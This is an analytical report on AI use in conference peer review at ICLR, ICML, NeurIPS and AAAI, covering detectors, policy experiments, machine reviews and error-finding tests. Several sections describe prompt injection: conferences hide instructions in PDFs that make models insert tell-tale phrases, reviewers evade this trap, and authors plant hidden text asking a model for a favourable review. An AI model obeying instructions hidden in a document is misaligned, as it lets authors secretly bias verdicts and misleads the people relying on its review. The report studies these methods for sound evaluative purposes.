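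A paper gives a detector more text to assess than a review does. Pangram divides a long text into windows and scores it by the share of windows it flags, while most of the reviews in the study by Saha and colleagues fitted into one window. A 6,000-word paper has 60 windows of 100 words. If an author polished all of it and the detector wrongly flagged 3% of the windows at random, it would flag about two and have practically no chance of flagging half.

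But the errors may not be random. Saha and colleagues warn that an author's style could mislead the detector in many windows of the same paper. Their results suggest that the choice of model could do the same, since an author normally uses one tool for the whole paper, and Pangram was about ten times as likely to misjudge a review polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro as one polished by GPT-5.

The chairs added several safeguards. They shortened Pangram's windows from the usual 250 to 350 words to about 100, so that a few machine-written sentences would not count against a whole page. This reduced the share of papers scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. They also ran Pangram with its usual windows on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on similar subjects, and none reached 50%. They then set thresholds according to what else they knew about each submission.

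| Share of windows flagged | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | Several single-author papers by the same person, or another desk rejection for one of the authors | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors denied using AI or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Authors asked for proof | 123 |

Some of this extra evidence is weaker than it looks. If Pangram misclassifies a paper because of its author's style, it will probably misclassify another paper by that author, so a second desk rejection based on Pangram does little to confirm the first. A false declaration is better evidence because it is a separate act by the author. But the chairs treated a missing declaration the same way, and an author may have forgotten it.

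The chairs also tested whether Pangram would flag text edited in permitted ways. They had GPT-5.5 edit passages from ten papers, with edits ranging from proofreading to heavy line editing and translation, and Pangram flagged none of them. But they tested each kind of editing on only ten passages, so finding no errors for one kind rules out only error rates above about 26%. The test also used a single OpenAI model, and in the study by Saha and colleagues Pangram made its fewest errors on text polished by an OpenAI model.

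The 123 authors had until 15 June to show that their use of AI complied with the policy. They had to supply an online version history that included a draft from before the AI editing, one from just after it and the final paper, along with an analysis showing that the model had added no substantive content. Such a history is better evidence than a detector can provide, because it shows where the ideas came from. But the track's policy had not told authors to keep one, and an honest author who wrote offline might not have it. The 178 authors who were rejected outright could not appeal under standard circumstances, although a version history could have cleared some of them too.

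## A ban, a detection method and a randomized experiment: ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 submissions for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul and had 17,886 reviewers. The year before, it had banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026 it kept the ban for some reviewers and gave the others a more permissive policy. It also hid text in the papers to catch reviewers who broke the ban, and it assigned some of the papers and reviewers to a policy at random. The random assignment makes it possible to test the effect of changing the rules, which the ICLR figures can't show because they cover only one set of rules.

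### Two policies and how people chose

Under the ban, reviewers could not use a language model at any stage, except inadvertently through tools such as web search or a spelling checker. The permissive policy let reviewers use one to understand the paper and related work, and to polish a review they had written. They could upload the paper if the service did not train on users' data and limited how long it kept that data. They could not ask a model to summarize the paper, judge its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review. ICML suggested that a reviewer read the paper with a chatbot open for questions about the mathematics, write down every judgement outside the chatbot, and return to it only to polish the review.

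The conference's chairs had surveyed past reviewers before settling on two policies. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the survey closest to the final design, which only 74 people answered, about 40% strongly preferred a ban for their own reviewing and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. About 40% of respondents would have been hampered without a model's help in writing, and might have stopped reviewing. Any single rule would have put off a large group of volunteers.

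Allowing polishing meant the chairs could no longer treat signs of machine text as evidence of a breach. They also admitted in advance that they could not realistically enforce parts of the permissive policy, such as the limits on which chatbot services reviewers could use.

For each paper they submitted, authors either required the ban or allowed the permissive policy. Reviewers said which policy they preferred, or that they would accept either. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors required the ban for 29% of the 23,918 papers in the main track. Of the 16,824 reviewers who answered, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy and 50% would accept either.

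ICML gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers. Papers whose authors required the ban went only to reviewers under the ban, while other papers could go to reviewers under either policy. ICML put most of the flexible reviewers under the ban, so 63% of all reviewers were under it. Some reviewers were flexible only because anyone with a paper that required the ban had to be willing to review under it, even if the requirement was a co-author's choice.

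### Two phrases in every PDF

Before sending out the papers, ICML added an instruction to each PDF that people would not see but a language model would read, asking for two particular phrases to be included in the review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF, asked for a review and pasted in the answer, both phrases would usually be there. One was "A notable domain outlined by the manuscript", according to Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing's *How ICML 2026 Used Prompt Injection to Trap Automated Reviewers*.

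Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) introduced this kind of hidden-text watermark in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. They wanted a test that would not repeatedly flag people whose natural style resembles a machine's. The organizers therefore choose the phrases at random for each paper, so the choice does not depend on any reviewer's usual wording.

ICML drew each paper's two phrases from a list of 170,000, which gives about 14.4 billion possible pairs. A human review may well include a few phrases from the list by accident. If every review included eight, the chance that the first phrase drawn for the paper was among them would be 8/170,000, and the chance that the second was one of the other seven would be 7/169,999. Multiplying these gives a false match in about one review in 516 million.

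Reviewers under the ban wrote about 53,000 reviews. At that rate, the chance of at least one false match among them is about 1 in 10,000. The chairs published the same figure, though the eight phrases are only an assumption. With one phrase per paper instead of two, and the same assumption, ICML would have expected two or three false matches.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of making at least one false accusation in a whole set of tests. If every reviewer obeyed the ban, ICML would expect a false match at about one in 10,000 conferences of this size. This is far stricter than a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per review, which would produce about five false accusations at every conference.

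The calculation covers only coincidental matches. A reviewer who noticed the hidden line might also quote both phrases to complain about it, so a person checked every match before ICML acted.

The watermark is much worse at catching everyone who breaks the ban. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. A reviewer could also evade detection by removing the line, rewriting the output or using a model without copying anything from it. By mid-February a reviewer had described the trick on Reddit, in a post titled *ICML: every paper in my review batch contains prompt-injection text*. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues concede in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the method was public for almost the entire review period and may catch only the most careless cases.

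### The 497 rejected papers

ICML flagged and deleted 795 reviews, about 1.5% of those written under the ban. They came from 506 reviewers, 51 of whom had used a model in more than half of their reviews. ICML removed these 51 from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews.

ICML also desk-rejected 497 papers that the flagged reviewers had submitted themselves, about 2% of all submissions. For most papers, ICML requires one author to be nominated as a reviewer, and 398 of the 506 flagged reviewers were the nominated reviewers for the rejected papers. The other 108 were not nominated for any paper still under consideration, so ICML did not reject a paper because of them. If the 497 papers were as good as the average submission, about 130 of them would have been accepted.

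ICML had published the rule in advance. Its *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject every paper submitted by a reviewer who breaks the policy on language models, "regardless of the merit of the submission". The argument for this is that each paper takes up the time of about four reviewers, so its authors should supply a reviewer in return. If that reviewer hands the work to a chatbot after agreeing not to, the authors have not contributed their share. The review form also asked reviewers to confirm that they had followed their assigned policy, so a reviewer who knowingly broke the ban had to make a false statement.

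The objection is that most papers have several authors and only one of them broke the rule. The chairs had defended collective penalties before the deadline. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned that heads of research groups could lose all their papers if a co-author abused the system, even without their knowledge, and urged them to be vigilant. Collective responsibility makes sense for a paper, which every author can read before submission, but much less for a review, because reviewers must keep the papers they assess confidential. A co-author who asked to check the reviews would be asking the reviewer to break another rule.

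ICML could avoid some of this by penalizing the reviewer personally, for example by barring them from submitting papers the following year. Future co-authors would still be affected, but they could decide beforehand whether to work with that person. However, a ban next year probably deters a busy reviewer less than losing a finished paper now.

The penalties were also uneven. ICML ran the same test on about 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy and flagged 2.9% of them, or almost 1,000, but took no action. It could not easily have penalized those reviewers, because they were allowed to upload the paper and have a model polish their text, which could have introduced the phrases. The test could not distinguish this from a review written entirely by a model. Reviewers who had agreed to the ban therefore risked a penalty that the others did not, which gives them a reason to choose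 the permissive policy next time. One critic in *Nature*'s report on the case, excerpted in *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, said the measure "will only demotivate all the reviewers".

The chairs imposed the penalty because the reviewers had broken an agreement. They stressed that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They also reported that some of the reviewers had written to accept responsibility.

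### Hidden text and trust

NeurIPS also used hidden text in its 2026 review round, where critics objected more to the method than to the penalties. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap "that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair and a co-inventor of the method, said that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews copied from a chatbot.

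Auer found the hidden line after converting a paper to another format, assumed that its authors had planted it to influence a model's review, and at first rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper. The Reddit post about ICML describes nearly the same mistake. Telling reviewers that the organizers may have added hidden text makes this mistake less likely, but reviewers who want to cheat will then look for it.

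NeurIPS may also have lost some protection against false matches. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and one phrase reported from the conference was "The claims of the paper", which anyone might write. If NeurIPS reused phrases across papers, a reviewer who often uses those words could produce repeated false matches. Rao and colleagues had used random phrases to prevent this.

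### The experiment

Kim and colleagues, who include several of ICML's organizers, randomized papers and reviewers separately. For the first comparison, they started with the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy. They randomly assigned a tenth of these (1,686) to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy.

For the second, they selected reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. They randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Because 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, the researchers could compare the two groups' reviews and scores for the same paper.

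| Outcome | 1,686 papers moved to the ban | 15,191 papers left under the permissive policy | Average difference on the same paper (permissive minus ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | Not applicable |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.007 |

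The permissive policy made almost no difference to scores, confidence or acceptance. Reviews under it were about 7% longer in the comparison of papers and about 5.5% longer in the comparison of reviewers. Both differences were statistically significant, but an extra 250 characters is only two or three sentences.

The samples were large enough to rule out big effects on decisions but not small ones. The acceptance figures are compatible with the ban lowering a paper's chance of being accepted by up to about 2 percentage points or raising it by up to about 3.

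Equal acceptance rates also don't show that reviewers picked the right papers under either policy. If one policy led them to accept 50 weaker papers in place of 50 better ones, the rate would not change. Testing whether they picked the right papers would require an independent measure of quality, such as ratings from a second committee or a search for errors that reviewers missed.

The two comparisons answer slightly different questions. Moving a paper to the ban changed its reviewers as well as their rules, because the third of reviewers who preferred the permissive policy could not review papers under the ban. Also, by a rough count, reviewers under the permissive policy wrote only about 60% of the reviews of papers left under that policy, and reviewers under the ban wrote the rest. The comparison of reviewers avoids both problems, but it leaves out everyone with a firm preference, including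 the people who probably use language models most.

### A policy is not the same as its effect on use

The experiment would be a clean test of language models only if every reviewer under the ban had avoided them and every reviewer under the permissive policy had used them. To check this, Kim and colleagues ran Pangram's detector on 500 reviews from each of the two randomized groups. It classed 48% of reviews under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy as human-written, and the rest as machine-written or mixed. Detector errors and permitted grammar checkers may explain some of the mixed reviews under the ban, but probably not all of the 52% that weren't classed as human-written.

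The ban therefore reduced the share of reviews with machine text by only about 13 percentage points, so the experiment might well have missed a fairly large effect of the models themselves. If using a model changes a reviewer's score by *e* points on average, a 13-percentage-point difference in use changes the average score by only 0.13*e*. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from −0.067 to 0.071, so *e* could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5 points on the six-point scale.

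This calculation is rough because it treats all uses of a model alike. A reviewer who has a model write the whole review may give higher scores, while one who only uses it to polish the text presumably gives the same score as before. The permissive policy could also have changed how reviewers used models without changing how many of their reviews contained machine text.

Conference organizers may still find it more useful to know the effect of the policy than the effect of the models, because they can choose a rule but not how people respond to it. ICML's results suggest that average scores and acceptance rates will be about the same under a ban that many reviewers break as under a permissive policy that many stretch, so the choice depends on other things. A ban respects authors who do not want their unpublished work uploaded, as far as reviewers obey it, while reviewers say that a permissive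 policy saves them time.

### Longer reviews and higher ratings

In the comparison of papers, area chairs rated reviews under the permissive policy slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They may have been rewarding length, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that help from a model improves reviews.

Area chairs rated each review from 0 to 6, and the researchers then adjusted the ratings for how strict each area chair was. ICML's rating form lists "a short and dismissive review", generic reviews and reviews that appear to be fully machine-written under a score of 0, so an area chair who recognized a chatbot's style would have marked the review down. This would have worked against the permissive policy, but text polished by a chatbot is hard to recognize with any confidence.

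Across the papers, an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 higher. At that rate, the 250 extra characters under the permissive policy would account for a difference of 0.05. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, the difference in ratings between the policies fell from 0.08 to 0.04.

Area chairs may have been right to prefer long reviews, since a reviewer who has studied a paper closely usually has more to say, and length can be a fair sign of effort. Goldberg and colleagues, whom Kim and colleagues cite, found better evidence of a bias in an experiment at NeurIPS 2022. They lengthened reviews without adding useful information, and evaluators rated the longer versions higher. Language models can pad reviews this way in seconds, so length is becoming a worse sign of effort, much as good prose is in grant proposals.

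The comparison of reviewers showed no gain in quality, with a difference of −0.007 on the 560 papers that had ratings for both groups. But the confidence interval runs from −0.112 to 0.097, so a gain of 0.08 is still possible. If the gain in the first comparison was real, it could also have come from the different mix of people who reviewed the papers.

### What reviewers admitted

In July 2026, after the review process ended, Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey of reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs. They received 1,486 valid responses from a committee of 19,865, a response rate of about 7.5%. They did not invite reviewers caught by the watermark.

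Of the 732 respondents who said they had reviewed under the ban, 22.5% admitted to using a language model. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one use that policy explicitly forbade. Another 124 reviewers could not say which policy they had been under. Winners of ICML's Gold awards made up 41% of the responding reviewers but only 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this barely changed the results, to 23.3% and 35.9%, but the behavior of reviewers who did not respond remains unknown.

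The forbidden uses under the permissive policy were mostly borderline. About 24% of reviewers had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses. Many more had used a model in ways that the policy did not explicitly cover. About 41% had used one to check technical correctness, and 23% to expand their notes into full text. Detectors nearly always label such expanded text as machine-written. Reviewers who thought that some of their use had been inappropriate, or close to it, often blamed their workload, lack of time or uncertainty about the rules.

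The watermark, the survey and the detector give very different pictures of how often reviewers used models.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Survey respondents who reported any use of a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written (randomized reviewers) | 52% | 65% |

Part of the gap between 1.5% and 22.5% arises because the first is a share of reviews and the second a share of reviewers. The 506 reviewers whom ICML caught were about 4.5% of all those under the ban. The survey left them out, so its 22.5% applies to the remaining 95.5%. If the survey respondents were typical, these figures suggest that about 26% of reviewers under the ban used a model and that the watermark caught roughly one in six of them.

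Most of the others probably used models in ways that the watermark could not detect. Among reviewers who reported using a model, 74% had used it to edit or polish their own text and 67% to understand the paper. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to polish a finished review doesn't upload the PDF with the hidden line, and one who uploads it to ask about a theorem has no reason to copy the answer into the review. The 1.5% is therefore best read as a minimum for one kind of breach, in which a reviewer has a model write the review from the PDF and submits it more or less unchanged.

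The survey is harder to reconcile with the detector. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using a model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. Pangram's figures show a gap of only 13 percentage points. Some reviewers under the ban may not have reported their use, and those who answered the survey may have been more conscientious than the rest. Many under the permissive policy will have used a model only for reading, which leaves no trace in the text. The survey also compares people who mostly got the policy they had asked for, or at least accepted, while Pangram's figures come from reviewers whom ICML had assigned at random.

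How much we can learn about language models from the experiment depends on which of these is closer to the truth. If the ban cut reviewers' use of the models by 69 percentage points, as the survey suggests, the same calculation as before limits the models' average effect on a score to about a tenth of a point in either direction. That would be good evidence that models hardly affect scores, at least in the ways these reviewers used them. If the ban cut use by 13 points, the effect could be five times as large.

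The ban clearly influenced some reviewers. Of those who had not used a model and explained why, 62% mentioned the policy. Others did not trust a model's judgement or wanted to form their own. Among those who had used one, 76% said it saved time and 76% said it improved their reviews. The time saving is plausible, but Kim and colleagues found no such improvement in the ratings when they compared randomized reviewers on the same paper. People are also poor judges of their own reviewing. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that found no correlation between reviewers' confidence and the quality of their reviews.

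Area chairs, who had received no guidance on language models, used them about as often as reviewers did. Of the 160 who responded, 47% had used one for their duties, mostly to polish their writing or to combine points from several reviews. So even when an author required the ban, the area chair could have used a model to weigh up the human reviews without breaking any rule.

Many respondents doubted that any conference could enforce its rules on language models. Several praised the watermark but called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models could get around it. Only 29 of the 723 people who commented said they would prefer a different policy if reviewers did not comply, and they disagreed about which one. Some wanted a complete ban, arguing that any permitted use would gradually expand. Others wanted to allow nearly everything and judge only the finished reviews, saying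 that a rule nobody can enforce punishes honest reviewers. When Kim and colleagues asked what would help people write good reviews of their own, respondents most often wanted conferences to lighten the workload, with fewer papers per reviewer and a better match to their expertise.

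## Machine reviews supplied by conferences, and attempts to influence them

Kim and colleagues report that some respondents to the ICML survey wanted the conference to host a language model itself, with privacy protection and a fixed set of permitted tasks. Reviewers could still use other chatbots, but the organizers would know what their own model did and could test it. ICLR and AAAI, another large AI conference, had already run models openly, ICLR to comment on reviews and AAAI to write them.

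### Comments on reviewers' drafts

For its 2025 conference, ICLR used a system that checked reviews for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the system in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately drafted comments on it. Further steps merged the drafts and removed inaccurate or petty comments. Only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see the final comments, and the reviewer could ignore them. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

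ICLR divided the papers at random into three equal groups. The system was assigned to comment on no reviews in the first group, a random half of the reviews in the second and all of them in the third. This selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews for comment. The system posted comments on 18,946 of these and classified another 2,692 as needing none. Its comments on the remaining 829 failed automatic quality tests.

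Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This difference slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out the selected reviews that received no comments, most of which were already good. If reviewers revised those at the control group's rate, they revised about 24% of all selected reviews, still 14 or 15 percentage points more than in the control group.

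A revised review did not always mean less work for the authors. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open language models. The system pointed to a table in the paper with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked for results on Llama 3 instead.

Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the comments, so the figure does not describe the average revision. Reviewers who revised also added 80 words on average, and length alone can raise a review's rating, as it did for padded reviews at NeurIPS 2022. The reviews probably improved, but by less than the 89% figure suggests.

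The comments had no significant effect on average scores or acceptance. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of those with none. With groups of this size, the true difference could be from slightly below zero to about 3 percentage points. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers in the selected group. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement, but it could also mean the reviews gave authors more work.

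Follow-up surveys and interviews in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found a tension between saving effort and worries about fairness and accountability. Other organizers have since tried the idea. In 2026, ACL Rolling Review, which runs reviewing for several language-processing conferences, tested a tool that flags weak reviews. According to its *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*, the flags are only suggestions, because a flagged review may have nothing wrong with it and an unflagged one may still be poor.

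### A machine review for every paper

AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people on its committees. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled review from a language model and at least two from people. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system wrote all the machine reviews in less than a day for under $1 each. OpenAI donated the computing credits.

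The system examined each paper in five stages: its story (how it defines and motivates the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to test the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. People inspected an early batch of outputs and, at the end, the concerns raised by an automatic quality check.

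The machine reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and AAAI told reviewers that people alone would decide which papers advanced to the second phase. But senior committee members could read the machine reviews before making that decision, and only authors whose papers advanced could respond. A mistaken criticism could therefore have counted against a paper before its authors could correct it.

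AAAI asked authors and committee members how much they agreed with statements about each review, on a scale from −2 to 2. It received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about machine reviews. Respondents rated machine reviews better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The table shows five of those six and the three on which machine reviews were rated worse.

| Criterion | Better reviews | Average difference |
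|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | Machine | 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | Machine | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | Machine | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | Machine | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | Machine | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not containing technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

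Authors favoured the machine reviews more strongly than committee members did. They had a reason to, since only the human reviews carried scores that could get a paper rejected. Resentment of those scores cannot fully explain the preference, though, because authors whose papers were accepted also found the machine reviews more thorough. The respondents were a self-selected minority, and all of them knew which reviews came from the machine.

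About 47% of committee members agreed that the machine had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. In written comments, the most common complaint was that it judged novelty and significance poorly. Only 14% said that the machine review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper.

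AAAI's pilot gave every paper a machine review, so it had no control group and can't show whether the reviews changed or improved any decisions. AAAI could have tested this by withholding the reviews from a random tenth of the papers.

### Finding errors

Researchers usually plant errors in papers and count how many a machine reviewer reports, because opinion surveys can't establish how many of a paper's errors it finds. Biswas and colleagues did this with papers from the previous year's conference. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 30 recent preprints, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several on 10 psychology papers.

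Google's researchers instead used real errors from papers that their authors later corrected or retracted. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a paper into sections, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and merges the findings into one report.

| Test | Errors | Best system | Comparison |
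|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues, AI papers | 783 planted | 64% (the AAAI-26 system) | 43% (one prompt) |
| Jayaram and colleagues, mathematics and computer science | 29 real | 90% (Google's tool) | 55% (one request to the same model) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | 71% (their own system) | 12% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | 81% (GPT-5.5, long instructions) | Under 3% (two small models tuned for reviewing) |
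| Litvak, psychology | 100 planted | 71% | 30% (the weakest system) |

These rates are far higher than the 21% of flaws that a small offline model caught in the British grant applications, but the tasks differ. A reviewer can see a wrong sign in an equation on the page, but can only notice that a team lacks a key person by thinking about what the project needs. Litvak's results fit this. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which he had created by deleting information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake.

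The number of errors caught depends heavily on the choice of system. With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%, though Gemini caught 37% with detailed instructions. A conference's announcement that it will use "AI" to check papers is therefore little guide to how well it will check them.

Google's 90% is the highest rate but also the least certain, because finding 26 of 29 errors is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 96%. The corrections were already public, so the model's training data may have included some of them. Someone had also already noticed all 29 errors, and errors that nobody has noticed may be harder to find.

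Even a good checker can't guarantee that a paper is free of serious errors. Suppose 30 of 100 papers contain a serious error, and a checker flags 70% of those papers and no others. It clears the remaining 79, and 9 of them contain a serious error.

The systems also raise false alarms. Zubeldia and colleagues found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems on unaltered papers, with mathematics the main source. Litvak did not measure false positives. He found that all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, but combining their reports also means including every system's mistakes. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, each run of a model lists 10 possible problems and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. Someone who runs it ten times must check about 100 suggestions to find a single serious error.

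Authors have tried Google's tool on their own drafts before submitting them to the theory conference STOC and to ICML. About 12% of the 124 authors who answered the STOC survey said the tool had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report that 35% of ICML authors whose papers contained theory said the same, and that 31% of those with experimental results ran new experiments because of the feedback. One STOC author had to add seven or eight pages after the tool found a bug that had gone unnoticed for months.

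Only 65% of the ICML respondents and 56% of those at STOC found the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and many authors must therefore have spent time on incorrect criticisms. The two published accounts of the ICML survey also differ on how many respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful. Google's paper gives 91% and the retrospective gives 73%.

Checking during review is newer. Kim and colleagues report that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has tested how well several AI reviewers assess a paper's soundness and is deploying one of them. TMLR needs the help because it now receives 500 submissions in 19 days, compared with about 60 days previously. Editors could also check published work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker for published AI papers that proposed correct fixes for 76% of the mistakes it identified.

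### Papers written for a machine reader

Authors who know that a machine will read their paper can write for it. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that some have hidden instructions in their papers asking a language model for a favourable review. Earlier experiments had shown that such text can sway machine reviewers. Most conferences forbid hidden instructions and desk-reject a paper if they find them. At ICML, they can also trigger the collective penalties that Agarwal and colleagues defended.

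ICML also hid text in papers, but that doesn't excuse authors who do so, because ICML's text left a trace for the organizers to check, while an author's instruction secretly changes the verdict in the author's favour. Authors also can't claim to affect only reviewers who let a chatbot do their work when they submit to a conference like AAAI-26, where the machine review was official and broke no rules.

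Organizers can search a file for hidden text, but rewriting of the visible text is harder to deal with. Baumann and colleagues, who call this "paper laundering", had a language model rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 without human help or new research. Scores from machine reviewers rose by 0.45 points on average. ICLR, like most conferences, lets authors use AI to improve their writing, so an author could do this without breaking any rule.

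The rewriting model had seen the first machine review of each paper, so part of the gain may have come from addressing that review's criticisms rather than from better style. This hardly matters for a conference, because the research was no better in either case, but it makes it harder to tell what machine reviewers favour. A rewrite can also change a paper's length, tone and confidence at once, and the average gain doesn't show which of these changes produced it. The result is good evidence that machine reviewers favour text a model has rewritten, but weak evidence that they favour long papers or bold claims.

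Bias toward famous authors is easier to address. Human referees reviewed a paper much more favorably when it carried a Nobel laureate's name, and a model trained on human writing could well have the same bias. But AAAI removes authors' names before review, which hides the most obvious cue from both human and machine reviewers. Journals that show reviewers the names would have to remove them before giving a paper to a model.

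Baumann and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and Claude models, which newer models have since replaced. Later models are better at finding errors, but that doesn't make them less likely to favour fluent writing. Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether a system detects a specific mistake, not how it judges significance or novelty. A model could do very well on that test and still give a higher score to the more fluent of two equally good papers.

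After laundering, the papers' average similarity to one another was also 6.5% higher. Machine reviewing could therefore make papers more alike if many authors revised their work to get better reviews from the same few models, even if reviewers' judgements remained as varied as before.

### How alike machine reviewers are

Reviewers' judgements would probably become less varied. Baumann and colleagues converted reviews into embeddings and measured how similar they were. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.81 when written by people and 0.88 when written by machines. The gap was wider between reviews of different papers, at 0.47 for people and 0.65 for GPT-5.1. The machine reviews also repeated stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in as many as 1% of the human reviews.

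The difference was much smaller in the real ICLR 2026 reviews. Reviews that Pangram labelled as fully machine-written had a similarity of 0.486 across papers, compared with 0.467 for the rest. Real reviewers use various models and instructions, and many of the other reviews also contained some machine text. A conference that ran a single system on every paper would be closer to the simulation.

Machine reviewers also gave higher scores than human reviewers. GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while humans averaged 4.3. A conference could correct for this by ranking the scores, but the ranking would be harder to correct, because machine scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores, compared with 0.49 between machines.

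Human scores also predicted ICLR's decisions better. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average score from machine-written reviews about 71% of the time. This is weaker evidence that human scores were more accurate than it seems, because area chairs read the reviews before deciding and may have ignored those that sounded like a chatbot. The gap may therefore reflect how much the scores influenced decisions rather than how accurate they were.

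### From advice to a vote

The evidence best supports offering machine reviews to authors before they submit. A false alarm may waste some of an author's time, but it can't cause a paper to be rejected, and the author is usually the person best able to tell whether the criticism is right. Jayaram and colleagues warn that papers without obvious mistakes may look stronger than they are and take more effort to judge. Polished grant proposals pose a similar problem, but repairing a proof, unlike polishing a sentence, improves the research. NeurIPS offered authors Google's tool in 2026 and kept the results from everyone involved in reviewing.

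Using AI to comment on reviews is also fairly safe. In the ICLR experiment, the only large randomized test of any of these roles with published results, many reviewers acted on the comments and scores hardly changed. The benefits and drawbacks are probably both modest.

An extra machine review is defensible for checking correctness if, as at AAAI, it is clearly labeled, gives no score and does not reduce the number of human reviewers. Authors should also be able to respond to it before anyone decides on the paper, which AAAI did not ensure. The case is much weaker for judging novelty and importance, where AAAI's own participants found the machine reviews inadequate. Jayaram and colleagues raise the possibility of machines writing half or even all of a paper's reviews, with people only making the decision. A strong objection is that machine reviews are similar to one another, so a second one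 adds less than a second human review would.

Giving machines a vote raises the same problem, and adding more machines would not solve it. If the correlations of 0.15 and 0.49 held for any number of models, the average score from infinitely many of them would correlate with human scores at 0.15/√0.49, or about 0.21. Human reviewers can also be wrong, so a low correlation doesn't prove that the machines are. But a conference would need some evidence that machines can tell which papers are better before giving them a vote, and catching planted errors is not enough. A vote would also give authors a reason to launder their papers.

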